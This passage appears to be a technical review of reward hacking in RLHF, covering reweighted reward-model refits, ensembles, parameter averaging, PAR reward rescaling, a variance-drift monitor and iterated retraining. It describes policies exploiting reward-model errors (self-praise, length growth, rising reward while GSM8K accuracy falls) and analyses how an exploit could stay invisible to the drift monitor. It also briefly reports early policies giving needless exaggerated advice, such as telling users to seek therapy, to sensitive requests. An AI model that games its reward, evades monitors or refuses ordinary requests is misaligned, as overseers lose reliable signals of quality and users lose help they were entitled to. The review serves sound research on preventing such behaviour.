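The gains are large for summaries and about three points for chat. Only the first row is an average over several runs (three). When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The refits add about 100 minutes to a run of nine hours. Each further stage helped less. In a single run, the win rate was 71.7% after three stages, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

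### Variance, bias and what produced the gains

Ackermann and colleagues also prove an error bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted model's loss on current outputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the largest possible weight, and $C$ is the largest possible loss for one pair. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the reward model could fit $N$ random labels. Both terms shrink to zero as the data grow, so the weighted fit is consistent, unlike the ordinary fit. But both are proportional to $W$ and typically shrink only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the same guarantee requires $W^2$ times as many pairs. If the two answers in some pair have each become 100 times as likely, $W$ is at least 10,000 and $W^2$ is at least 100 million.

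In the straight-line example, this soon becomes a problem. An output's weight is $e^{mz-m^2/2}$, and the mean square of the weight under the starting policy is $e^{m^2}$ for one output and $e^{2m^2}$ for a pair. Dividing the number of pairs by the mean square for a pair gives roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative. At $m=2$, only halfway to the true peak, the mean square is $e^8$, or about 2,981, so 100,000 pairs count as about 34. At $m=4$ they count as fewer than one, because nearly all the weight falls on a few pairs that happened to lie far out.

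The usual compromise is to *flatten* the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In the example, this is the same as fitting the best line for a policy with mean $\eta m$ instead of $m$. The fit becomes less noisy but aims at the wrong policy:

| Exponent $\eta$ | Slope at $m=2$ (correct: 0.50) | Pairs that 100,000 count as | Slope at $m=4$ (correct: 0) | Pairs that 100,000 count as |
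|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 34 | 0 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 13,500 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 61,000 | 0.75 | 13,500 |
| 0 (no correction) | 1.00 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |

With $\eta=0.5$, the slope doesn't reach zero until $m=8$, where all of the gain in true value has been lost. Flattening also loses the guarantee, because the fit no longer approaches the best model for the current policy, even with unlimited data.

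In the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.001 and put a mixture of the two policies in the denominator, which caps the unflattened weight at 10. After flattening, no pair's weight can exceed 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.90. They say this exponent roughly gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios for answers of 106 tokens, but that would take an exponent near 0.01. The refits in the table above therefore weighted all pairs almost equally.

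Other results also suggest that the weights contributed little. Without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO. Every exponent helped, but the win rate showed no trend across them, even though the largest makes the weights far more unequal than the smallest. In another comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference to the current policy while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two thirds of the three-stage gain came from the new reference, though these are all single runs. Weakening the original KL penalty did not match the full method.

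Refitting may also help for a reason unrelated to the weights. If the newly fitted model makes different random errors, a policy that has started to exploit the old model's errors loses some of its advantage. Refitting with equal weights would test this, but Ackermann and colleagues did not try it. They found that refitting more often gave worse results, although the theory predicts that it should help. They suspect the cause is the value function, which is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

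Even ideal weights can't help with outputs that are missing from the data, such as the overrated output in the earlier example, which had a starting probability of one in a million. The method also requires the probability of each labeled answer under the policy that generated it. Developers often don't have these probabilities when a dataset combines answers from many models.

### Several reward models instead of one

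Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds can score unfamiliar outputs differently. An *ensemble* combines several of these models and rewards the policy with their mean score or, more cautiously, their lowest. Suppose one of five models scores an output 2 points too high and the other four score it correctly. The mean is then 0.4 points too high, and the minimum is correct. If all five models score the output 2 points too high, the mean and the minimum are both 2 points too high as well.

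*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), an early study of ensembles, showed that a policy trained using one reward model may not improve according to another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this overoptimization, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning seed differed. Even then, some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors.

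The advantage of separate pretraining makes sense because models that share their pretraining probably respond similarly to features that never differ within a labeled pair.

Full ensembles take a lot of compute because every output needs several scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, in which the members share most of their network and differ only in a final layer or in small added sets of parameters. According to that review, the added parameters worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers in one comparison.

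Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help. Suppose each of $J$ scorers has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is $\rho$. Then the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),$$

which is the variance of $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent scorers. With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of scorers is worth more than two.

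The calculation also applies to selection. If a generator draws $K$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest mean score, that score overstates the output's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ bounds the variance of the mean's error. This bound leaves out constant offsets and assumes the errors are not heavy-tailed. For $K=1{,}000$ and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 3.7 points with one scorer and 1.7 with five independent ones. If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.9 points with five scorers and 2.6 with infinitely many.

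This analysis covers a single search among sampled outputs. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a generator that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay equally well behaved given everything the generator has already seen. Long training tends to violate that condition because it steers the policy toward outputs that the scorers overrate.

Some methods subtract a penalty when the scorers disagree, but Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement can't reveal errors the scorers share. For any shared error $h$ that differs between outputs, the scores are the same whether the outputs have quality $q$ and every scorer overrates them by $h$, or the outputs have quality $q+h$ and every scorer is right. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore distinguish the two cases.

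Comparing the ensemble with one stronger judge doesn't fully solve the problem either, because random errors in that judge look like an error that all the scorers share. A developer can remove the effect of these random errors by using two judges with independent errors, such as an exact answer checker and a language model from another family, but that requires new judgments from outside the ensemble.

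Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward during training where an ensemble's value estimates differ or human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robots, which are much simpler settings than text or images. The method assumes that the typical size of a reward error is limited by an increasing function of the two uncertainties. Shared errors break that assumption because they don't show up as disagreement. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, which found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

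A more recent test with a language model is consistent with the older findings. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on language models' evaluations of its solutions, without an answer key. The reward curve was smoother with several evaluators than with one. But late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, declined, just as with a single evaluator. The policy had apparently found strategies that earned high reward from all the evaluators. So an ensemble mainly corrects errors that differ between its members, and in a long enough run the policy can learn to exploit the errors they share.

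### Averaging the parameters

WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, rather than their scores, into a single model, so scoring takes no more compute than with one ordinary reward model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways to train a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, including WARM. For WARM, they averaged five reward models fitted with different seeds and learning rates. After one pass over the prompts, the policy trained with the averaged model won 60.7% of comparisons with the supervised model it had started from, according to a language-model judge, while the policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 0.1%.

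This result shows that averaging can prevent a severe collapse over a run of that length. Its drawback for longer runs is that averaging parameters generally works only for networks that started from the same pretrained model. A developer who uses it gives up the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found makes ensembles more robust.

### Compressing extreme scores

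Fu and colleagues mainly propose to rescale the reward. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference answer from the supervised model and applies the sigmoid function:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new reward is the probability that a person prefers the policy's answer to the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest near the start of training, when the scores of the two answers are about equal, and levels off once the policy's answer scores far higher.

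The sigmoid is a *monotone* function, meaning that a higher score always gives a higher result, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. If the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, the bad answer still scores higher after the transformation. Agreement therefore doesn't change, and a policy with unlimited training would still move toward the top-scoring outputs.

The size of the gaps changes. The table shows three answers to one prompt, with the advantages GRPO would calculate for them. The third answer exploits the reward model.

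| Answer | Lead over the reference | Advantage | After the sigmoid | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −0.98 | 0.50 | −1.38 |
| Good | 2 | −0.39 | 0.88 | +0.41 |
| Exploit | 8 | +1.37 | 1.00 | +0.97 |

Before the transformation, the exploit raises the group's average reward so much that training makes the good answer less likely. After it, training makes the good answer more likely too, though it still raises the exploit's probability the most.

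Once every answer is either good or an exploit, the exploit's lead falls from 6 points to 0.12. Under the idealized growth formula for a rare pattern, the exploit then takes about 50 times as long to spread. GRPO removes most of that delay because it divides by the standard deviation, which gives a single exploit among good answers the same advantage whether its lead is 6 points or 0.12.

Fu and colleagues did find a smaller benefit with GRPO than with PPO, but they explain it differently. They argue that very large rewards are hard for PPO's value function to predict, which makes the policy updates erratic, whereas GRPO has no value function. Both explanations could be right. Their experiments support the benefit for PPO better than their theorem does, because the theorem's upper limit on the variance of the returns is a million at the settings they used.

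The comparison of methods, again after one pass over the prompts, gave these win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the supervised model, with a correction for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid of a centered score | 47.6% |
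| Score from the parameter-averaged model | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping limits the reward but failed completely, probably because its ceiling depends on the running mean and so rises with the scores. The simple rescaling performed nearly as well as PAR, which suggests that the exact shape of the curve matters less than reliably limiting the influence of high scores.

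In a second set of experiments, PPO with the original score collapsed on models from the Gemma and Llama families. On Gemma2-9B the win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, while PAR remained stable throughout. Qwen3-4B never collapsed, with or without PAR. Two of the researchers also judged 200 answers from PAR-trained policies and preferred them to the reference 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the language-model judge's 68.5%.

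Fu and colleagues report that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mostly keeps the policy near that quality for longer, so exactly when training stops matters less. They suggest stopping when the reward levels off, which a developer can see without outside evaluation.

That signal depends on the reward model, not on true quality. The sigmoid is 14 times flatter at a lead of 4 points than at zero, so in the straight-line example, training would slow down at the same place whether the true peak was at 4 or at 8. PAR also causes some saturation itself. Like a fixed set of anchors, a fixed reference stops separating answers once the policy is far enough ahead. Improving an answer by one point raises the reward by 0.23 at the start, but by only 0.004 when the answer already leads by 5 points.

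### Several dimensions with a monitor

A single score can rise because one aspect of an answer improved while the others got worse. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL), Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a preference model that compares answers along three dimensions, which they interpret roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The model learns from ordinary comparisons and places each answer at a point in a separate plane for each dimension. The positions of two answers in a plane determine which one wins in that dimension and by how much, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model can represent circular preferences, which a single score can't.

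For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. An answer's score $\hat s_l$ in dimension $l$ is its average result against the other seven. The algorithm normalizes these scores within the group, separately for each dimension, so that no dimension dominates merely because its scores have a larger scale. It then adds up the three advantages, each multiplied by $m_l$, which starts at 1. The paper describes weights that vary with the prompt, but the main experiments used equal ones. When Umer and colleagues normalized all three dimensions together instead, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 56.5% to 52.3%, and the average answer grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens.

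The monitor looks at how the variance of the scores divides among the dimensions, and measures how far this profile has moved since the start:

$$\alpha_l(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s_l)}{\sum_{l'}\mathrm{Var}(\hat s_{l'})}, \qquad \mathcal{D}(t) = \sum_l \alpha_l(t)\,\log\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}.$$

The idea is that when a policy exploits one dimension, its answers differ mainly in that dimension. While the drift $\mathcal{D}(t)$ is above a threshold of 0.2, a controller takes two actions:

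1. It multiplies each $m_l$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_l(0)/\alpha_l(t)}$ and rescales the three multipliers so that they average 1.
2. It multiplies the KL coefficient by 1.5, up to a maximum of 0.20.

Suppose each dimension starts with a third of the variance and the shares change to 70%, 15% and 15%. The drift is then 0.28, so the controller lowers the first multiplier to 0.56, raises the other two to 1.22 and raises the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.015. If the drift stays high, the coefficient reaches its maximum after eight such steps. Once the drift falls to or below the threshold, each step moves the multipliers 1% of the way back to 1 and lowers the coefficient by 1%. The coefficient takes about 300 steps to return from its maximum to 0.01.

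Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs (passes over the prompts), with preference models of two sizes. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4-turbo is also the judge.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
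| 2B | on | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8B | off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8B | on | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Between epochs 2 and 5, the win rate without the controller fell by 9.35 points with the smaller preference model and 8.10 points with the larger one. With the controller, it rose by 1.25 and 2.51 points, respectively. Normalizing each dimension separately was therefore not enough to prevent a late decline. Training for five epochs also tests stability better than comparing best checkpoints, because it shows what happens after the peak.

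It is less clear that the controller worked as the paper describes. At the end of epoch 3, the drift in the uncontrolled runs was 0.18 with the smaller model and 0.11 with the larger, both below the threshold of 0.2. Yet the controlled runs were already almost 4 points ahead. A threshold of 0.4 should have been even harder to reach, but with the larger model it gave a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 52.8% without a controller. Perhaps the drift rose much higher during these epochs and fell again before they ended. Otherwise, runs may differ by a few points by chance. Umer and colleagues report no error margins, and at epoch 2, when the drift in the uncontrolled run with the larger model was only 0.04, that run was 2 points ahead of the controlled run.

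The controller could also do harm when scores on one dimension saturate because the answers have improved. If all the answers become equally safe, the safety scores hardly vary, and normalization amplifies the remaining noise. The controller then gives safety a larger multiplier because its share of the variance has shrunk. Umer and colleagues report a related problem at a low threshold of 0.05, where the win rate was only 52.4%. They attribute this to the controller undoing legitimate learning.

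### Exploits that the monitor would miss

The drift depends only on the dimensions' shares of the variance, so it stays at zero if an exploit increases the variance of all three by the same factor, however large the exploit becomes. This could easily happen, for example if the preference model rates self-praising answers as more helpful, more accurate and safer, so that one phrase raises every dimension at once. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case either, since it applies when an answer gains in one dimension and loses more, after weighting, in the others.

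Even an exploit in a single dimension is visible only part of the time. Suppose the three dimensions start with equal variance, and a pattern raises an answer's score in one of them by four standard deviations. The pattern adds variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that contain it.

| Share of answers with the exploit | Drift, one dimension raised | Drift, all three raised equally |
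|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.003 | 0 |

The drift rises above the threshold when slightly more than 20% of the answers contain the pattern and falls below it again at almost 80%. If the odds of the pattern grew by about 10% per step, as they did for the lexical exploit in the rubric experiments, the controller would have about 29 steps to act. If the exploit continued past that point, the monitor would show a healthy run while almost every answer contained the pattern, because the answers would no longer differ in it.

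The monitor also requires the preference model to stay frozen. Refitting it would change the meaning and scale of the dimensions, so the starting profile $\alpha(0)$ would no longer be a valid baseline. A developer who retrained the preference model during the run would have to record a new profile each time, and any exploit that had already spread would count as normal.

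## Retraining the reward model during the run

New comparisons of the policy's current outputs give the reward model information that recalculating old comparisons cannot. A developer can collect them during training, use them to retrain the reward model, and continue the run, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its outermost loop. How well this works depends on where the new labels come from and what the developer does with the old comparisons and the old policy at each retraining. A reward that keeps changing may also destabilize the policy.

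### Fresh comparisons from people

Retraining the reward model during the run is older than language-model chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agent practiced maximizing the current predicted reward. At the same time, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior, and the reward predictor trained on all the comparisons so far. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

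Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. A predictor trained only on this early data captured part of the true reward, and maximizing its predictions could lead to bizarre behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. An untrained agent rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained little information about the value of scoring.

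In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers found a similar problem with language models. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed early in policy training but later diverged, with the unused model giving lower scores. The researchers attributed the divergence to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring answers.

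Their remedy was *iterated online RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained the best policy they could, had people compare its answers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and then trained a new reward model and a new policy. To check that the new comparisons were better and not just more numerous, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with equal amounts of data and the same settings. They trained the first policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers, and the second's on about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of best-of-$n$ answers and 15,000 of answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. People clearly preferred the second policy.

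Even with the new data, the reward model's accuracy varied with the source of the answers. The version trained on all the data predicted 74% of people's choices between early models' answers, 70% between best-of-$n$ answers and 67% between the trained policies' answers. The researchers attribute this decline to good answers being harder to tell apart. People's ratings of the policies still did not match the reward model's predictions.

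More labels don't help if the labelers are asked the wrong question. For the harmlessness data, people tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more harmful* of two answers. These comparisons show what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Many early policies responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users to seek therapy. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and hoped to have people pick the best answer in future.

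*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, calls it crucial to collect new reward-modeling data as the policy improves, so that the reward models "remain within distribution".

### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

These projects changed many things between rounds, so they don't show which choices matter. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, varied the choices separately. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion took the place of human labelers. Each round went as follows:

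1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preference between them.
2. A new proxy reward model trained on the comparisons.
3. The policy trained against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

Nearly every configuration ran for four rounds with eight random seeds. Wolf and colleagues compared these options:

| Choice at each round | Options |
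|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round only; a sample of the same size from all rounds; all rounds pooled |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; mean or minimum over all rounds' models; one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting point for the policy | Latest policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final parameters; the original supervised policy |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score at that distance, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. Training it on all the comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Using a sample from all rounds worked slightly better than using only the latest round.

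Pooling also gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round it had about 4,000 comparisons to learn from, while the other two options still had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, so part of pooling's advantage may come from quantity. But results also improved when the reward model used only the latest comparisons, and it had no more of those in round four than in round one. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even without more data, as they did in Anthropic's test with equal amounts of data.

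Combining the reward models from different rounds helped little when they had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, taking either the mean or the minimum of their scores worked considerably better, and both nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

The gains leveled off after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, because a few badly overrated outputs hardly change the mean. In every round, the two distributions moved closer at first, then apart again at high KL divergence. Retraining reduced the errors, but new ones still appeared when the policy moved far enough.

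These are small models, and the gold model applies one consistent standard, which human labelers don't.

### Why an exploited policy is hard to rescue

The policy's starting point mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the supervised model was most robust, although it discards what the policy learned and limits how far training can go. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted with the same kind of data improved every time. Blending the parameters gave steady progress on average but could not restore the runs that had overoptimized most.

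Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of entropy. The growth formula for a rare pattern shows how this slows recovery. In the earlier example, an exploit that began in one output in a million took 276 updates to reach half of all outputs. Suppose it has since spread to all but one output in a million, and a retrained reward model now scores it lower by the same margin. The policy then needs another 276 updates to bring the exploit back down to half of all outputs. Real training would take longer, because the policy would first have to sample an output without the exploit. A restarted policy avoids this delay because it has not learned the exploit.

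A second difficulty affects the labels. A comparison provides information about a pattern only if one output has it and the other doesn't. If a share $p$ of outputs contain the pattern, the share of informative pairs is $2p(1-p)$.

| Share of outputs with the exploit | Informative pairs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 180 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 180 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

Once nearly every output contains the exploit, even a thousand comparisons between the current policy's outputs teach the reward model almost nothing about it, and the new model may overrate the exploit just as the old one did. The developer therefore has to retrain while the exploit is still spreading, or compare outputs from different checkpoints. Anthropic's researchers did something similar because they worried that reinforcement learning would make the policy's answers too uniform. They collected comparisons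 from several snapshots and several rounds at once. However, outputs from distant checkpoints differ in many ways, and the labels don't show which difference mattered.

A developer can also choose the pairs by how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees about them. Christiano and colleagues did this but found that it worsened results on some tasks.

### Labels from a rule

People can't label new outputs at every update, so methods that retrain the reward model continuously have to get their labels automatically. The source of those labels determines which errors the retraining can correct.

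*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that checks math answers. It also trains a scorer, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. In each training step, GRPO first updates the policy using the scores. The scorer is then trained on new pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question.

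Hong, Yan and colleagues trust the program when it accepts a solution but not when it rejects one. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but so were 28% of those it rejected, usually because it couldn't parse the answer. The correct solution in each pair is one that the policy wrote and the program accepted. To make the incorrect one, a separate copy of the starting model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program checks that it no longer matches.

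They trained two small policies on 10,000 problems. The table shows the average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Program alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen scorer | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Scorer retrained at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(These are plain averages of the five scores. The paper prints 38.9 for the frozen scorer on Qwen, which doesn't match its own columns.)

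With the frozen scorer, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120 while its mean reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Retraining the scorer prevented the collapse, and accuracy kept improving while the reward stayed around 0.5. But retraining beat the program alone by only half a point, so a developer might reasonably skip the learned scorer on problems like these.

Hong, Yan and colleagues also tracked the scorer's accuracy on a public benchmark during training. It stayed at about 89.7%, fluctuating by less than half a point, which shows that the constant updates didn't damage the scorer's existing abilities. But a fixed benchmark doesn't measure the scorer's accuracy on the policy's current solutions.

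It is also unclear why the method works so well. The incorrect solutions are rewrites by another model, so they may not contain whatever trick the policy has found. Perhaps the pairs, which differ mainly in the final answer, train the scorer to rely more on the answer, which makes many tricks less effective at once. Or perhaps the scorer changes often enough that no trick keeps earning high reward for long.

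PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), gets its labels from a similar source. It alternates between updating the policy and updating a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. The process reward model learns from whether the final result is correct, so nobody has to label the steps. This limits the method to tasks with checkable results. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on open-ended requests with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with PRIME won 43.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for ordinary GRPO with a frozen reward model.

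### Labels from the reward model itself

For open-ended requests, Wang, Wu and colleagues propose that the reward model label the new outputs itself. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score clearly above this prediction become positive examples, those clearly below it become negative examples, and the method discards the rest. The reward model then learns to score the positives further above the predicted average and the negatives further below it. The required gap starts large and shrinks as training continues.

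The argument for retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs is that they are hard examples. A policy that maximizes a flawed score moves toward outputs that the reward model gets wrong, and these are the most useful for retraining it. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove a version of this claim, but only by assuming that policy training exposes the reward model's errors and that the reward model's loss responds to them.

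Starting from a reward model with 3 billion parameters, they measured its average accuracy on six public benchmarks after different kinds of retraining.

| Retraining of the reward model | Outputs from Qwen2.5-3B | Outputs from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on old comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring answer against lowest-scoring | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Proposed method, group average in place of the learned prediction | 69.0 | 68.6 |
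| Proposed method, policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Proposed method | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gain is at most 1.3 points, and simpler versions of the idea gave no gain or did serious harm. The comparison with a frozen policy only weakly supports the argument about hard examples. With Qwen3-4B the difference is 0.8 points, and about two thirds of it comes from a single benchmark.

The policies improved as well. Qwen3-4B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with the original reward model, 53.3% with a reward model that learned alongside the policy, and 54.2% when a new policy was trained with the finished reward model. The last result suggests that the gains came from a better reward model rather than from the reward changing during training.

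Retraining a reward model on its own labels can't correct an error that it makes consistently. If it overrates self-praise, answers containing self-praise score above the average, become positive examples and score even higher after the update. The straight-line scorer has the same problem. It scores the larger $z$ higher in every pair, so it always labels the larger $z$ as better, and the refitted line slopes upward again, both at $m=4$, where it should be flat, and at $m=8$, where it should slope down. Repeating this retraining would therefore never stop the policy at the true peak.

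Self-labeling might make the reward model more consistent by extending its confident judgments to similar outputs. That could explain a modest gain on benchmarks, which contain outputs from many models. These benchmarks don't measure whether self-labeling prevents reward hacking during a long training run.

### Labels from demonstrations

A third source of labels is a set of example answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behavior. It trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration rather than one of the policy's own. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. Despite the title, language models, mostly GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations, with one set for adults and another for children.

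The discriminator is deliberately simple, which makes its faults easy to see. It combines only eight features of an answer, including length and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, using 44 weights and a constant. After the first fit, length had a large positive weight for both audiences.

Wiliński and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy that had already learned from the demonstrations. With the discriminator frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator scores how typical an answer is of the demonstrations, yet by the end a random demonstration outscored a random policy answer only 7.6% of the time. When the researchers refitted the discriminator on recent answers during training, answers stayed near 648 tokens and demonstrations outscored them 54% of the time.

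The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy to the original model, leaving out ties.

| Features and starting point | Frozen | Refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| With length, from the original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length, after learning from demonstrations | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, from the original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, after learning from demonstrations | 83.7% | 84.6% |

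Refitting made a large difference only where the discriminator had a shortcut to exploit. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, but a developer has to identify the shortcut first, and a reward model with billions of parameters has no short list of features to inspect.

These labels record only whether an answer came from the demonstrations or the policy, so they don't measure its quality. Training on them corrects any visible departure from the demonstrations, including the growth in length, and the labels never run out because every new answer from the policy is another negative example. But this includes answers that are better than the demonstrations. As the policy's answers become indistinguishable from the demonstrations, the discriminator's output approaches one half for every answer, and the reward stops separating good answers from bad ones. The method can therefore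 bring a policy up to the level of the demonstrations but is poorly suited to improving it further.

### Does a moving reward destabilize training?

If the reward changes whenever the policy does, the algorithm no longer has a fixed goal, and the reward and policy might keep changing in response to each other without settling. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes the changing reward as a caveat of the approach.

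The straight-line example is simple enough to check this exactly. When the policy's mean is $m$, the best line for its current outputs has slope $1-m/4$. Suppose that the developer refits the line at the start of each round with unlimited accurate labels, and that the policy then moves by $k$ times the slope:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + k\left(1-\frac{m_t}{4}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_t - 4 = -4\left(1-\frac{k}{4}\right)^t.$$

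Here $k$ measures how much optimization takes place between refits. If the KL penalty has strength $\beta$, its reference is the policy at the start of each round, and the policy reaches its optimum in every round, then $k=1/\beta$. True value peaks at $m=4$.

| $k$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | approaches 4 |
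| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | stays at 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 | approaches 4 from both sides |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | alternates forever |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −5 | 17.5 | −16.25 | swings ever wider |

With $k=2$, the mean true value after three rounds is 1.84, close to the maximum of 1.875. With $k=8$, it stays at −0.125, its value before training, even though every refit is perfect on the outputs it uses.

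A changing reward can destabilize training, but the instability here comes from the policy moving too far between refits. The slope of the best-fitting line equals the rate at which mean true value rises with $m$, so refitting in every round amounts to ordinary gradient ascent on the true value, with step size $k$. Training fails at $k=8$ because the steps are too large, as it would with any gradient method. With a frozen scorer, by contrast, the slope stays at 1, so the policy moves smoothly past the peak and never comes back.

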